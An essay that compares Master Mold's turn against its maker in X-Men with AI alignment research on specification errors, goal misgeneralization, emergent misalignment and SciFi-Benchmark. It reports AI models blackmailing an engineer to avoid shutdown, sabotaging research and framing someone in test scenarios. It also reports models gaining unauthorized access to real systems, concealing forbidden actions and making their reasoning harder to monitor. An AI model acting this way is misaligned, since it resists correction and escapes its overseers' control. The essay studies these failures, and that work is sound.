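*X-Men '97*, the Disney+ continuation of the series, makes Master Mold a weapon again. In the first episode, the X-Men destroy the remains of a Master Mold in a Sahara junkyard and catch Trask. In the fifth, an upgraded Master Mold and an army of Sentinels attack Genosha, now a mutant nation, and kill thousands before Gambit dies destroying the Master Mold. The machine once gave Trask orders, but people can now unlock it with his DNA. Fandom's *X-Men '97 Season 1 6* quotes Trask telling the villain Mister Sinister, "I gave you my DNA to access Master Mold", and begging to be killed for what happened.

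The rebel is now Bastion, who is part human and part machine. TV Tropes describes him as a descendant of every Sentinel from Master Mold onwards, and says that Master Mold's voice drove him mad as a child. He converts people, including Trask, into Prime Sentinels and then activates them around the world. Master Mold wanted to put machinery in the heads of a few world leaders, whereas Bastion puts it into ordinary people, turning the humans Sentinels are supposed to protect into Sentinels.

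Beau DeMayo, the head writer, told viewers to watch "The Final Decision" as "homework" before the season finale of 15 May 2024. Marvel had fired him weeks before the series began. GamesRadar+, reporting his post, wrote that Magneto joins the X-Men against the Sentinels in 1993 but seems much less willing to do so in 2024. Kelly is another good reason to rewatch the old episode, which ends with him telling the press that mutants are human beings. In the new finale he is president, and his government fires missiles at an asteroid while the X-Men are on it, trying to stop Bastion from crashing it into the Earth.

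The second season, which ended in August 2026, has much less to do with this. Joe (2026), in *X-Men ’97*, a review for the site The Nostalgia Spot, says the first season centred on the conflict between humans and mutants, whereas the second is about Apocalypse, a villain he describes as a literal god. *Recap* (2026), from the site Laughing Place, also treats the finale as the end of the threat from Apocalypse. Joe liked the season but prefers X-Men stories about persecution.

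## How the episode compares with real AI systems

Trask gave Master Mold an order and got a result he didn't want. AI researchers have several names for this kind of failure, depending on whether the fault lies in the order, the categories the order uses, or what the machine learned in training.

### The order and its categories

A specification error is a mistake in how a machine's makers state its goal, so that the machine can pursue the goal faithfully and still produce a result they did not want. Trask's mandate contains one because it assumes that mutants are not human. A Sentinel that classified mutants as human would follow the mandate by protecting them too, which Trask would hate. This is an error only relative to what Trask wanted, since the world would be better off with that result.

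The takeover is harder to explain this way, because an order to protect humans from mutants doesn't include running the world's governments. One could blame the order for its omissions, as Kate Pryde does in the comics when she complains of "fatally broad parameters". Trask never said that the Sentinels must keep taking orders or leave people's brains alone. But almost every instruction has omissions like these, and if they count as specification errors, nearly any disobedience becomes the fault of whoever gave the order.

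"Ontological crisis" is a more exact term for the moment when Master Mold stops treating humans and mutants as separate. An agent plans with a model of the world, or ontology, and its makers may state its goal in terms of the things in that model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) notes that if the agent later adopts a better model, the original goal may no longer be well defined. The agent has to resolve this crisis before it can plan how to achieve its goals. A medical robot ordered to keep a patient's four humours in balance would face such a crisis once it learned modern physiology.

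Master Mold's crisis is milder than the robot's because mutants, unlike humours, exist, and they remain a recognizable group within humanity. The machine can therefore translate its old order into the new terms in at least three ways: protect non-mutants from mutants, protect everyone from mutants, or protect everyone from everyone. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving such crises, but the episode doesn't show whether Master Mold has one. Master Mold chooses the third translation, which is the furthest from what it was doing before, and doesn't mention the other two.

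### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This can happen even when the training signal was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments to demonstrate it, using small programs that learn to play video games by trial, error and reward.

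One of the games was CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still got through the levels as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

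The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But in training, "go to the coin" and "go right" always led to the same place, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent running right will often bump into the coin by accident. A baseline agent, included to check how often this happens, got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

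The remedy was to vary the training levels more while keeping the reward the same. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better if only 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level.

Master Mold only partly fits the definition of goal misgeneralization. It stays more or less competent and pursues a goal that Trask did not intend. But Trask's order was faulty from the start, so the correct training signal is missing. The episode doesn't show any training either. Master Mold acts on an instruction, and its opinion of mutants changes, whereas in CoinRun the position of the coin changed.

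Another of the 2021 experiments is closer to the episode. An agent in a maze collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the extra keys were useless. But the agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and it routinely collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests.

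Trask's Sentinels captured mutants to protect people. If Master Mold learned from their work, it might have come to value capturing people for its own sake, and continued when there was no longer any reason to. This would explain why it wants to control everyone, which its stated argument doesn't, but this is a guess, and nothing in the episode suggests it.

### When language models misbehave

Unlike the programs in those experiments, language models can discuss their goals, and researchers have since found that training changes their behaviour in stranger ways.

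In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a narrow set of answers containing computer code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, the models wrote insecure code but also began to behave in toxic ways when people asked them about other things. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

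Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code framed as educational, and neither kind of training had this effect. The educational code was insecure too, so insecure code can't be the whole cause. Perhaps the models learned something about the kind of assistant that gives people dangerous code without a good reason.

This isn't goal misgeneralization either, because the training examples really were bad. But the models became bad in many ways after training on examples that were bad in one narrow way. Master Mold broadens similarly when it moves from mutants to everybody, though in its case viewers can point to the step where this happens.

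Good behaviour can spread from narrow training as well. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to train an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, not to do this. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate and the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

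| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but it reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with the reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

The examples in the second row all showed an AI doing the right thing in situations much like the test, but they barely reduced misbehaviour. Adding the reasons reduced it much more. The advice in the last row worked as well as 28 times as much text about scenarios like the test, even though the user faced the dilemmas and the AI only had to discuss them. The quality of the advice also mattered. Misbehaviour went back up to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution,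 Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check of its conduct. This result is probably more important, because a model can learn to pass one test without improving much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues also say that even a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

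Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside the models, was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes some training that carried over to new situations but also reports that the most obvious kind carried over little.

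Developers can't always find the cause of unwanted behaviour and remove it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes attempts at Google DeepMind to remove unwanted behaviour from Gemini, Google's model, by deleting the training examples that seemed responsible. This often worked surprisingly poorly. Gemini had learned partly from answers written by another model, its "teacher". For some small sets of questions, having a different teacher answer them eliminated one unwanted behaviour, blackmail, while deleting the questions did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know exactly which examples, or which features of them, pass the behaviour on.

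### A machine that explains itself

Trask has an easier problem than researchers working with real AI systems. Master Mold reasons from an explicit rule, announces its conclusion, and makes an obvious mistake. The agent in CoinRun had no argument for running past the coin, and a model can become malicious without one after learning to write insecure code. Arguing with either system would not have corrected it, so the researchers had to change the training.

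Some models do argue for their actions, however. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of a model that decides to blackmail Kyle, an employee who is about to decommission it. The model's task is to serve American interests, and it reasons that it can't do so once it has gone, so it should use what it knows about Kyle's affair to stop him. It acknowledges that this "could be considered blackmail", but puts its directive first.

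The model's reasoning here sounds more like Master Mold than anything else in this research. It starts from the task its makers gave it and concludes that the task permits something they would obviously forbid. After the training on advice, the model considered the same blackmail, rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepted that the company's leaders were entitled to shut it down. Master Mold, which said "I am giving the orders now," did not accept its makers' authority.

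The argument for blackmail may not be the real cause of the behaviour, though. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acts like the AIs in such stories, a pattern it most likely learned from science fiction. They have some evidence for this, since the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It also behaved better after training on invented stories about AIs with good values, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In one experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution, mixed with stories like these, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

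If they are right, stories like "The Final Decision" may have contributed a little to the behaviour they seem to predict. Nobody has traced any such behaviour to this episode, and it would be one story among a great many.

Master Mold is also unusually open about its plans and reasons. Researchers can rely less and less on such openness from real models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. He also mentions that AI systems have tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

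Fictional dilemmas are only moderately good evidence about conduct, and Engels and Nanda call the blackmail scenario "highly contrived". But in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and a mistake in an outside company's setup let them reach the internet. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in one of the institute's own tests, in which testers had intentionally given it internet access.

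Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these cases to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Master Mold has the second fault and arguably the first. But the models went too far in carrying out a task that stayed narrow, whereas Master Mold gives itself a much bigger one.

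### Putting science fiction to a language model

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) directly compared fictional machines with real models in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a language model list 824 films, series, novels and science books in which a robot or AI makes an important decision, then turn those moments into 9,056 questions, each with several possible answers.

X-Men does not seem to be in the set. The alphabetical list of television series goes straight from *Wolf's Rain* to *Zoe and Raven*, and no X-Men title appears in the expected place among the films or the fiction. The set includes Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" and the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, but not "With Folded Hands".

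The best-known results come from a much smaller set of 51 questions based on six works, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*. Three people judged which answers were desirable, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the same answers. Its judgments matched theirs 79.4% of the time without a constitution (a list of written rules) and up to 95.8% of the time with one. The machines' decisions in the original stories matched human values only 21.2% of the time.

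A version of Asimov's Three Laws that a language model had amended scored highest. A single rule, "Do what is best for humanity", scored 91.0%, although it closely resembles the Zeroth Law that gets Asimov's robots into trouble. Its score fell to 44.4% when the researchers told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad, while the best of the long constitutions, at around 300,000 characters, still scored 92.3%.

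One of the questions accidentally resembles Master Mold's argument. In it, Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, says "I am designed to protect them from themselves" and concludes that humanity must be neutralized. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the language model got the film's plot wrong, since Skynet attacks in the film because it considers humans a threat to itself. The human judges rejected the nuclear strike and approved of the alternatives, such as holding off and telling humanity about Skynet's concerns.

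The gap between 95.8% and 21.2% is less impressive than it looks. The higher figure covers only the 189 of 264 answers on which the judges were unanimous, which are probably the easy ones. The two figures also measure different things. Gemini had to sort all the answers into good and bad, and guessing would have got about half of them right. The fictional machines were judged only on what they did, which their writers had chosen to make a good story.

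Judging an answer is also much easier than acting well. The test shows that a model can recognize a nuclear strike on humanity as a bad idea when asked, but not what the same model would do with a task to finish and a way to cheat. The model that planned to blackmail Kyle did so even though it knew what blackmail was.

In an automated analysis of the stories, Sermanet and colleagues found that machines made bad decisions most often because they misinterpreted their directives (14.8%). They conclude that this plot device doesn't match modern AI. They are probably right that today's models rarely misunderstand an instruction so badly, but Master Mold could probably have understood its order too, and it took over anyway. A better test would be to put a model in charge of simulated Sentinels, give it Trask's order, and see whether it asks him what he meant before acting.
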